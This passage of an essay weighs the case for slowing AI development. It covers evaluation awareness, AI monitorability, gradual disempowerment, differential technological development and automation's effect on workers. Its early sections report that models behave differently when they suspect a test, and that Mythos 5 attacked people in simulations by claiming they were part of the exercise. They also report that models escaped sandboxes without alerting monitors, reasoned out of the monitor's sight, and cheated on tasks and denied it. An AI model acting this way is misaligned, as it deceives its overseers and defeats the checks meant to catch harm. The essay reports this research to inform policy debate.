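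Without that estimate, nobody can say how much of the fall from 39% to 3.1% would also appear outside tests. A model might misbehave half the time when it thinks a situation is real, but never when it suspects a test. Testers would see such a model misbehave in only 2% of runs if it suspected a test in 96% of them, but in more than a quarter of runs if it suspected a test in 43%. This is an extreme case, and the real effect could be far smaller. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed on whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

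Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often argued, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said this would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A model's belief that it was only being tested is therefore a poor excuse for such behaviour, which the researchers advise testers to count as important evidence of misalignment.

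These findings matter to the case for restraint mainly because they weaken risk evaluation. Good results from Mythos 5.2 are harder to interpret than the same results from a model whose reasoning never raised the possibility that it was being tested. The findings do not show that Mythos 5.2 is hiding bad intentions.

### Stronger models are harder to watch

Developers often use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked how well this works across the models AISI tests before release. They found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

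凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI study, describes an experiment that measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take about 40 minutes. Monitoring a model's written reasoning reveals little about the reasoning it doesn't write down.

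In the other experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64% of its runs, even though AISI tested a version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

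This is compatible with Anthropic's sandbox results because the two experiments measured different things. Anthropic measured how often a model left the sandbox without being asked, and Mythos 5.2 did so much less than Mythos 5. AISI measured how well a model could escape unnoticed when it tried, and Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier models. If Mythos 5.2 really is less willing to leave and stays that way, its greater ability to escape may do little harm. If not, people are less likely to notice an escape in time. Anthropic's result supports learning from weaker systems, while AISI's supports slowing down until monitors improve.

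Asking models whether they cheated is not a reliable way to find out. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models in another AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Testers have also struggled to keep up with models' capabilities. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The tasks were too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities, though METR thought the model's progress was roughly in line with the existing trend. So a model can improve at the usual rate and still exceed what its testers can measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment is low. But he is not convinced that the company's tests of whether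 models can help with biological weapons would catch a sudden change in advance, since each model looks only a little better than the last.

Outside evaluators depend heavily on what developers choose to show them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expected to work under different terms in future.

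### Does alignment training carry over?

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so good behaviour has to carry over to new ones. If a developer trains a model on cases much like those in a test and its score improves, the model may have learned to respect limits in general, or only to behave well in similar cases. The developer would need to test it on quite different tasks to find out which.

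One reason for doubt is that in simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 often attacked even when its answers acknowledged the harm to real people, so it could answer a question correctly and still act wrongly.

Anthropic rates the expected harm from severe hidden faults that appear only in some situations as low, but acknowledges that such faults may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. If alignment training worked only in narrow settings, the case for restraint would be stronger, because a system with real power would be in a situation unlike any in its training.

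Good behaviour also has to carry over to more capable models. If a training method worked across many new situations in today's models, developers would have a reason to try it on stronger ones, but the results could still differ.

### Answers that may come too late

Irving draws a stronger conclusion than Carlsmith from this uncertainty. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and calls for a pause now. The estimate, which he does not claim is precise, reflects several basic disagreements about the future and safety of AI that he expects to remain unsettled until it is too late to change course.

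One such disagreement came up in Irving's interview with 80,000 Hours. Rohin Shah, a former colleague of Irving's at Google DeepMind, had argued that models would not learn to attempt to take over the world, because developers will mostly train them on tasks lasting a week or perhaps a month, which is too short for a takeover to work. Irving called this "a completely wrong argument". Both men have spent years on AI safety, and a test on current models could not easily show which of them is right about much stronger ones.

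Irving's argument can hold even if the probability is below 50%. If the decisive evidence will arrive only after AI systems can resist correction, then waiting for it means accepting the risk, whatever its size. This is the main difficulty with relying on gradual progress for warning.

But a pause does not automatically produce the missing answers either. If researchers can find out whether a safety method works only by testing it on a system capable of taking control, they could spend ten years on weaker systems and remain unsure. A pause would therefore be more useful if theory could explain why a method should keep working in stronger systems. Irving wants researchers to use the time for a much wider range of theoretical and experimental work. In TIME's 2024 profile *Geoffrey Irving*, he described alignment as solvable but said that progress was slow.

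### Evidence that would weaken the case

The safety case for restraint would become much weaker if researchers showed that their safety methods keep working as capability grows. Developers could provide the most convincing evidence by predicting, before training a new model, how a particular method will affect its behaviour, then applying the method without redesigning it. Success over several generations of models would be stronger evidence than a new fix for each one. Anthropic's sandbox results could be the start of such a record, but a large improvement between two models does not show that the same training would work on a third.

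The results would also have to hold when models do not suspect a test. Developers could compare a model's behaviour when it shows signs of suspicion with its behaviour when it shows none, and publish the difference. Monitoring would also need to improve at least enough to keep up with models' ability to avoid it. According to 凤凰网, AISI has so far seen no sign that the present decline will reverse by itself.

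Even a long record of success would leave some doubt about the first system that could take control. Carlsmith warns against demanding something close to proof, because a long delay has risks of its own. A developer whose predictions had held for five generations would still have much better grounds for building a sixth than one who had found each generation's faults only after releasing the next.

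## How people could lose power step by step

People could lose control of their future even if every AI system did what its owner asked. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen through ordinary decisions, such as a company replacing some staff with cheaper software or a ministry automating its paperwork. Each decision may be sensible by itself, but after enough of them people might have no real influence over the economy, culture or the state, and no way to regain it.

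Progress here is gradual in the strict sense, but people could still hand over their roles quickly. Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with the paper, writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people could easily pass the point of no return in less than five to ten years. If AI adoption stays as slow as it is in 2026, the handover will take longer, but that alone would not prevent it.

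### Why institutions serve people

People influence governments and companies openly when they vote or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people may get even more influence from being needed. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs staff and customers, so neither can treat people too badly for long. This influence is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has needed people.

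If AI could do people's work, institutions could prosper while treating people worse. People would still have their votes, but they would have few other ways to put pressure on officials who ignored them.

Rulers' need for workers and soldiers has never protected people very well. Dictators have had that need too, and have oppressed people anyway. But as Mowshowitz points out, even dictators have had to keep people alive and productive and avoid provoking a revolt. A ruler with enough AI might not have to do any of this.

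### Work, culture and government

A company that replaces workers with cheaper AI can undercut its competitors, who then have to do the same or lose business. As people earn less from work, they might still live well on shares or public payments. But companies produce for whoever has money to spend. If AI systems controlled more and more of the spending, companies would devote more of the economy to what those systems needed, such as computing infrastructure. In the worst case, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy, making some necessities unaffordable even if entertainment cost almost nothing.

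People may get no warning from their wages that they are losing power. Kulveit and colleagues based a model on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In it, wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before AI can do all of them.

People may also lose influence before AI can run anything on its own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will probably first have to compete with people working in teams with AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, even though their human members have let AI distort their judgement, important work will reflect human values less and less.

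Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear with that community. AI systems can now write stories and arguments and pass them to other AI systems, so a harmful idea might spread no matter how badly its human followers fare. Tom Davidson calls this a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*.

A small example began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody character called Sydney. What users and journalists wrote about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models. By 2025, a few lines of text could make unrelated models behave the same way.

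People might enjoy more human culture than ever and still have little say in how culture develops. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have new tools and larger audiences but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

Governments have shared power partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers to compete with their neighbours. This need encouraged them to build schools and extend political rights. Duvenaud told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that arose for this reason. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can decline to apply a cruel rule. Replacing them with AI systems that reliably followed orders would remove that check. Better alignment, which makes an AI takeover less likely, could therefore make this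 problem worse.

### A government that lives on AI companies

Suppose a government taxes income at 30% and spends $10 billion on education, which raises its citizens' later earnings by $50 billion. The government gets $15 billion back in tax, a profit of $5 billion. Once AI does most of the work, the same education might raise earnings by only $5 billion and bring in $1.5 billion in tax. The government would then lose $8.5 billion, and might earn more by building power stations for AI companies.

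Voters could still demand good schools, but a general strike, which would once have emptied the treasury, would now hardly affect it. The AI companies, meanwhile, could do great damage by threatening to move their data centres abroad. A minister who had to choose between voters and the companies would have a strong reason to please the companies.

People's loss of economic power would then spread to politics. The companies could spend some of their profits on lobbying for lower taxes and on media that praised government by AI. If the government paid everyone an income to replace lost wages, people would depend for their living on officials who no longer relied on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that the state could simply correct the economic problems.

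The nearest real example is countries that live on oil, whose governments have less need to tax people and can use the oil money to keep elites and the army loyal. Yet Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, so the source of a government's money does not alone determine how it treats its citizens. Norway also had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run the country. Mowshowitz thinks a government's need for people's work matters more than its need for their taxes, because officials must take the threat of a strike or rebellion seriously.

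### Slow decline or sudden collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another way small changes could end in catastrophe, which she calls accumulative risk. Many small disruptions weaken society until a further shock, perhaps a modest one, makes it collapse for good. She contrasts this with the more familiar decisive risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or irreversible decline.

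She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake material has made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Society might survive any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to handle. A government that few people believe, for example, will struggle to organise them during a blackout.

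Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a visible collapse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that might keep getting richer after people had lost control of it. Resilience directly addresses accumulative risk, since a society that recovers between shocks does not build up damage. It would do less against gradual disempowerment, because people could become unnecessary even in an economy that withstood every shock.

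*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "existential catastrophe" only for cases where people have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining their influence. A country that automated its tax office but could still reverse the decision would not qualify.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for describing a society that slides towards disaster, with each change reinforcing the next and no meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise against AI and countries to take different paths, perhaps with serious conflict well before AI could run society. His objection makes the scenarios doubtful as forecasts, but it is less reassuring about the danger, because people can resist most effectively while others still need their work. The 1,386 employees who signed Pacing the Frontier had some leverage because AI companies could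 not yet do without them.

### The US labour share in 2026

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, while corporate profits took a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. This looks like early support for the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who list the labour share among the things to watch.

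But most of the decline came too early for recent AI to explain it. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) uses a different measure, labour's share of income in nonfarm businesses. That share fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, but it had already been mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. It fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

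Economists disagree about why American workers' share of economic output has fallen. *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (International Business Times, 2026) mentions weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record their income. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) cites the economist Gregory Daco, who says the productivity gains so far predate AI.

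The 49.6% figure therefore does not show that AI has taken workers' income. Nor does it measure power, since wages can rise while labour's share falls, and some workers receive part of the profits through company shares. But if AI goes on to replace many workers, it will do so when their share of income is already unusually low. Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to measure AI's share of the economy separately from labour's and capital's, which would make AI's effect easier to see.

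### Could aligned AI warn people in time?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that people would lose power like this if developers solved alignment. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, he argued that shareholders, board members and officials would ask their AI systems whether a proposed change would make them lose power. They would do this out of self-interest, without needing to cooperate with anyone. They could even let AI make every decision, as long as it acted on their behalf. Greenblatt worries more that a few people will use AI to seize power from everyone else, which he thinks requires different remedies.

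Krueger replied that consulting people would be too slow. If AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, a company whose directors take days to decide will lose to one that lets AI decide. Greenblatt can answer that owners could delegate decisions and still keep the profits.

A harder objection to answer is that the most important AI systems will serve organisations instead of individuals. One participant in the discussion imagined asking an AI adviser how to avoid disempowerment. The adviser replies that only a massive reform of government would work, but that it cannot help because AI systems loyal to the government are supervising it.

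Duvenaud doubts that even loyal advisers would be enough. In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he imagines local governments in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. They might still fail to make peace, because those with weaker diplomats would fear losing power later under a complicated treaty. He is not certain, and thinks it depends on whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. The AI race is a discouraging example. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both say that development needs to slow, and they have had plenty of advice, but both companies are still competing.

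### Legal rights and earlier machines

The economist Tyler Cowen expects people to keep power because they will own the AI. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he predicts a decentralised world with many checks and balances, and sees little reason to think AI systems in China and America would collude against humans. Mowshowitz answers that people could lose power without any collusion, because owners can get more from their AI systems by letting them act freely, and those who insist on approving each decision will fall behind.

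Property rights may still protect people. *The case for AI property rights* points out that anyone who owns property has a reason to oppose seizing other people's, because theirs may be next. That would include AI systems if the law let them own property. But wealth does not always preserve power. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs, an example that Kulveit and colleagues take from the writer Beren Millidge.

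Many people own very little, so secure property rights would protect the rich much better than everyone else. Voters could keep electing politicians who rely on AI to write and interpret the laws. Greenblatt and Cowen give good reasons to doubt that all humans would lose power, but a small minority could keep power while most people lost theirs.

Earlier automation did not make people unnecessary, because when machines took over most farm work, people moved into jobs that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines left the thinking to people, while AI might eventually outperform people in almost every role, including new ones. Their argument depends heavily on this prediction. If people working with AI remain at least as capable as AI alone, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, institutions will still need people.

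### Whether delay would help

Most remedies Kulveit and colleagues propose concern how people use AI rather than how fast developers improve it. They want better measures of human influence, such as the share of major business decisions that AI makes. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI ownership of assets. A progressive tax on AI revenue could help fund human work in important sectors, and AI delegates could represent people in negotiations too fast for them to follow.

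They admit that limits on AI's influence would mostly be stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it, and a country that adopts such rules alone may fall behind the others.

This difficulty is an argument for restraining development. Mowshowitz thinks it would be much harder to control how every company and government uses AI than to stop the most powerful systems from being built. He calls waiting to build superintelligence the obvious suggestion, though he doubts that governments will adopt it. Krueger argues in *Stop AI Now* that stopping gets harder every day, as AI companies grow richer and more infrastructure comes to depend on AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they have already given up authority.

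But the handover will resume if competition resumes after a delay. Krueger accepts that a pause by the US alone would last only months or a few years. His organisation, Evitable, therefore seeks enforceable international limits, according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Trump administration objects to pausing because "the Chinese won't pause". Even an agreed slowdown might not keep people in work. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe a proposal, Plan A, under which only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs by the mid-2030s.

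Delay would be most useful if people spent the time securing legal rights and a share of AI's profits while employers and governments still needed them. Workers could strike now for a law guaranteeing these, but the same strike might achieve nothing once AI could do their jobs. Nobody yet has a complete plan for what the law should say, and Duvenaud describes research on the problem as in its "beta" stage. Meanwhile, governments could keep people in charge of particular institutions, such as the police and the courts, without slowing all AI development. That would preserve some of people's leverage with fewer drawbacks than a general slowdown, unless competition from other countries forced governments to abandon the policy.

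## Why the order of inventions may matter more than the pace

A government that kept people in charge of the police and the courts would change what AI does in society but not how fast AI improves. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a more general reason to care about the direction of progress. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay on the site of the research organisation Forethought, he shows that speeding up everything at once could be good or bad, depending on how humanity ends.

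### When faster progress is a loss

Ord imagines a burst of progress that puts science, the economy, institutions and moral norms a year ahead of where they would have been. Past progress has tended to make lives longer, freer and richer, which suggests that this would be good. But humanity will not last forever, and the burst might also bring its end a year closer.

Suppose quality of life is 1 in the first year and rises by 1 a year for ten years, after which humanity ends. The total is 55. Now suppose all progress happens a year earlier, so quality of life starts at 2. If humanity ends because an asteroid hits on a fixed date, the tenth year is at level 11 and the total is 65. If humanity instead destroys itself soon after inventing some weapon, the weapon also arrives a year earlier, leaving only nine years and a total of 54.

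If speeding up progress by a year also brings humanity's end a year closer, people live through the same years in the same order but miss the first one. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer. This is always a loss unless the skipped year was worse than nothing. Someone who thinks the suffering on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives, for example, might want to skip the present.

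Slowing down reverses the sums. If all progress stops for a year and then resumes, people live through level 1 twice.

| | End date fixed | End moves with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pace | 55 | 55 |
| All progress a year ahead | 65 | 54 |
| All progress a year behind | 46 | 56 |

In this example, a general slowdown gains little even if a catastrophe is coming, because it adds only one more year at today's level. It is a good bet only if the chance that faster progress would bring the end sooner is above 90%. Speeding up is a good bet if the chance of a fixed end date is better than 1 in 11. Ord thinks people who favour faster progress have overlooked whether the end date is fixed, though their case depends on it. He does not say which kind of ending is more likely or argue that progress is bad.

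The model leaves out the main reason people give for slowing AI, which is to make a catastrophe less likely rather than just delay it. Suppose the year's delay also gave people a 5% chance of avoiding the catastrophe and living another ten years at level 10. That chance would add 5 to the expected total, while the delay itself adds 1. The model is therefore a poor guide to the kind of restraint Carlsmith has in mind, in which researchers use the time for safety work.

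It also delays everything at once, which nobody can do. If people could delay only the dangerous weapon by a year while the rest of life kept improving, they would gain a year at level 11 and the total would be 66, much better than if everything were delayed. The gain would be smaller for AI, because AI also contributes to the improvements.

MacAskill, another philosopher, questions the assumption that value builds up year by year, since it might instead come from a fixed stock of resources. If people will eventually use the same stock no matter when they reach it, they may lose nothing by skipping a year.

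### Betting on speed

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* accepts Ord's reasoning but still favours speed. A civilisation that destroys itself probably does so early, while it lives on one planet and governs itself badly. A civilisation that lasts until an outside event ends it has probably spread widely and created far more value. If both futures are equally likely, people should do what helps in the one where more is at stake, which is to go faster. The essay concedes that the answer changes if self-destruction is 15 times as likely and the long future only 10 times as valuable. It also admits that going faster may make self-destruction more likely. This is a bigger problem for the argument, because acting as if the long future will happen could prevent it.

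Another simple argument for speed appears in Cotton-Barratt's *Differential progress and information hazards*, which considers a world where the risk each year depends on how advanced technology is, and fades once technology has advanced far enough. The best plan in that world is to hurry through the dangerous stage. If the risk is 1% a year, shortening that stage from ten years to five cuts the chance of disaster from almost 10% to about 5%. Some economists have developed this idea in growth models that include existential risk.

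But the argument works only if technology and cooperation between countries advance together. If they can advance separately, the danger depends on which gets ahead. Cotton-Barratt thinks that the direction of progress plausibly affects the total risk more than its speed does, and that people have more influence over the direction.

### Differential development

In 2002, Bostrom proposed changing the order of inventions, an approach he called differential technological development. He wanted people to delay dangerous technologies and hasten beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, for example, they could fund vaccines, antiviral drugs and detectors while putting off work that leads to weapons.

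Changing the order of inventions was an alternative to slowing technology as a whole, which Bostrom did not want. He considered a permanent halt to technological development itself a catastrophe, and he doubted that bans on profitable technologies would hold. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may be good enough even if a few people cheat, because they do little damage, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating weapons could kill everyone. So even if people cannot prevent a technology forever, it matters what they have ready when it arrives.

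In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth getting early, because people would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help them survive other inventions. People can therefore agree that the order of inventions matters and still disagree about whether to slow AI.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for research funders, regulators and companies. They took low-emission energy as their model and looked for technologies that could reduce a risk in one of three ways:

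- A safety technology changes the risky one, as carbon capture does for a coal-fired power station.
- A defensive technology limits the harm, as a vaccine does.
- A substitute does the same job with less risk, as solar panels do.

They call this one way of finding policies, not a replacement for wider regulation. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the later journal version, says the approach requires people to foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives, and finds that both are sometimes possible. Gradual progress in AI capability should make foresight easier, but if the steps come quickly, people will still have little time to build anything.

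Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that there was no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas.

Sandberg also looked at past attempts to ban technologies and found that bans worked best when the equipment was large, expensive and easy to see, when few people wanted the technology, and when a single authority could decide. The US failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s, largely because the code was so easy to copy. A 1995 United Nations protocol prohibited blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and most countries have supported it, although some developers have since made lasers that dazzle people. Frontier AI's data centres are large and visible, which favours a ban, but demand is enormous and many governments and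 companies would have to agree. Sandberg found no ban that worked completely, which is one reason he wants more work on speeding up protective technologies.

Ord prefers the broader term differential progress, which includes moral and institutional progress. Some economists apply similar reasoning to jobs and want developers to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Ord also notes the uncomfortable consequence that if advancing everything would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the other parts must be worse than advancing everything. That might be a reason to delay science, technology and economic growth in general, not only weapons.

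### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, turned differential development into a programme that technology enthusiasts could support. The Center for AI Safety's *Defensive Accelerationism* describes his November 2023 essay as a response to investor Marc Andreessen's pro-technology manifesto and to effective accelerationism, a movement whose supporters want progress to go as fast as possible. Buterin agreed that technology is usually good for people, but thought AI might be an exception.

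His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), gives the idea's full name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin favours technologies that make defence easier relative to attack and do not require people to hand more power to a central authority. He thinks these aims support each other, because easy defence lets people stay safe without giving up their freedom. When attack is easy, they either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or accept a protector who may then rule them permanently.

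He illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Sewage monitoring has caught two earlier outbreaks, but a new virus gets through. Its genetic sequence is public within a day or so, and people update their pocket air testers to detect it. Most buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough for each case to infect fewer than one other person on average. The pandemic ends within two months without compulsory lockdowns.

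Buterin thinks slowing technology in general postpones large benefits and lets anyone who secretly cheats get ahead. He accepts that restraint has worked for a long time in some cases, including nuclear non-proliferation, but doesn't expect it to work forever.

His optimism rests partly on past successes, such as how better technology helped to deal with smog, acid rain and ozone damage. Critics object that people had years to notice and correct those problems, but might get only one chance with superintelligence. Gradual progress weakens this objection for harms that start small, but not for an AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to take control.

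### A pause button

Defensive acceleration does not rule out restraint. The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that it would take too long. People could build all the defences they needed if powerful AI were fifty years away. But if AI might match humans in three years and become superintelligent three years later, people would have to slow the dangerous work as well as build defences.

Buterin's answer in January 2025 began with legal liability for the people who use AI and the companies that build or offer it. He also suggested making equipment owners liable if an AI hacked their equipment and used it to cause a catastrophe, which would give laboratories and data centres a strong reason to improve their security. He preferred liability to detailed rules because rules go out of date. For example, SB 1047, a 2024 bill in California, covered models that cost more than $100 million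 to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained one of the best models of the time for about $6 million.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Each industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that shut it down unless it received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would keep every chip running, so the bodies could not stop most users while exempting an army. Home computers would be unaffected.

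He thinks a year of "wartime mode" could easily achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. But he calls liability and the pause button temporary stopgaps, because he expects that anything a supercomputer can do, a laptop will be able to do about five years later. People would have to use the extra time to build defences.

Like Carlsmith, Buterin wants to build the ability to slow or stop AI development before deciding to use it. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centres. Basu reports in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* that Buterin replied that it would be better to create a pause button for use if the risks became more acute.

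A pause that deep would be poorly suited to controlling the order of inventions, because it would interrupt vaccine design and software repair along with dangerous research. It would also cause more disruption as AI spread through the economy and more hospitals and businesses came to depend on the chips. Slow diffusion limits that disruption for now.

### Telling protection from attack

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, told the magazine Big Think that he did not find the idea of defensive technology coherent. "Defensive of who, from what?" he asked. Governments can describe surveillance and censorship as defence, and companies can describe monopolies the same way. Buterin's opposition to concentrated power rules out many such cases, but it may also rule out some defences that would work. Buterin is also wary of weapons designed for defence, because their inventors cannot control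 how people will use them in the next war.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests a more modest test: whether a new technology would shift the balance toward attackers or defenders. This doesn't require settling which side has the advantage overall. The answer can still be unclear, because the balance might refer to how often attacks happen, how much damage they do or how much effort they take. For example, a new security tool could make attacks rarer but the successful ones worse.

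An air filter easily passes this test, but many AI systems do not. RFdiffusion, an AI tool for designing proteins, speeds up vaccine development, but similar tools could help someone design a pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that building AI for defence may also speed up attacks, and that the effect on the balance between the two is sometimes unpredictable. Cotton-Barratt argues more generally that the next steps towards a safe version of a future technology can be almost the same as those towards a dangerous one.

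Frontier AI is an extreme case because one model can do many things. A model that finds software flaws will help whoever runs it. Giving defenders access first, as Toner recommends, changes the order in which people get the technology but not the order of invention.

Developing defences first may not be enough in every field. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends spreading technologies that favour defenders and restricting those that could help attackers cause a catastrophe. It predicts that AI will favour attackers in biology and critical infrastructure. An engineered virus can multiply while researchers are still working on a cure, and someone attacking a power grid needs only one flaw that its owners have missed. Air filtering offers partial protection against engineered viruses because it can work even against a virus nobody has seen before.

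*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about defences because they would have to be adequate in every important field. If there were five such fields, each with an independent 90% chance of adequate defences, the chance that all five had them would be only 59% (0.9⁵). The threat of retaliation would not make up for weak defences, since it may not deter terrorists. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that defensive technology helps only the companies that invest in it.

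### When redirecting AI means slowing it

Suppose a dangerous AI capability is four years away and the defence against it will take six. To have the defence in time, people could finish it two years sooner, delay the capability by two years, or gain a year from each. Only the delay would restrain AI development. Cotton-Barratt thinks it is usually easier to speed technologies up than to hold them back, which favours working on the defence. But if the defence involves testing a vaccine or replacing equipment in thousands of power stations, extra money may save only a few months, and delaying the capability would have to close the rest of the gap.

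Delaying a technology helps only if work on defences can continue without it. Schools could keep improving their ventilation during a pause in frontier AI. But if defenders need the next frontier model to find flaws in their software, delaying the model by two years would delay them by two years too, and the gap would not close. The safety benefit of a slowdown therefore depends partly on how much of the protective work requires frontier AI.

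The dangerous part may also be hard to separate from the rest. If people mainly fear AI that can design pathogens, they could restrict that ability and let most other work continue. But if they fear AI that can outwit its operators, the danger comes from the same general ability that makes AI useful for research and defence, so holding it back would mean slowing frontier AI. Developers could still improve narrower tools, and researchers could continue safety work.

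## Steering AI towards helping workers

The order of inventions also matters for jobs. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who were among the winners of the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, think companies put too much effort into AI that replaces people and too little into AI that makes people better at their work. They want governments to change that balance. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a public warning about AI and the economy (Buie-Moltz, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, 2026). The warning called for institutions that would "steer AI in a direction that complements humans" (quoted in MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

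In this section, gradual progress mostly means gradual diffusion. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (2026), Acemoglu expects AI to affect the economy slowly, for much the same reasons as Narayanan and Kapoor. If he is right, governments have some time to influence what companies build.

### A choice of direction

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson wrote that technology has no "preordained direction" (quoted in Gans, *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*). They argue that technology has increased inequality largely because of how companies and other powerful groups chose to use it.

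Acemoglu says in *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (Conversations with Tyler, 2026) that when Japanese, South Korean and to some extent German carmakers brought in robots, they also redesigned jobs and gave workers many new tasks, while American carmakers did not. The economist Joshua Gans, who disagrees with much of what Acemoglu's book says about AI, finds this comparison between countries compelling. Where workers had more power, companies made different choices and still competed worldwide, even though businesses often say they have to automate to stay competitive.

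### Tasks, jobs and wages

Acemoglu's theory treats work as a set of tasks, each of which a person or a machine could do. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which usually raises output per worker. This doesn't necessarily make companies want to hire more, though many people assume it does. Acemoglu and Johnson point out in *Rebalancing AI* that companies decide whether to hire based on marginal productivity, which is how much one more worker would add.

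Suppose ten people in a warehouse pack 100 boxes an hour, and an eleventh would pack ten more. The owner then installs robots that do most of the packing. Four people can load and supervise the robots, and a fifth would have little to do.

| | Workers | Boxes an hour | Boxes per worker | Boxes one more worker would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robots | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
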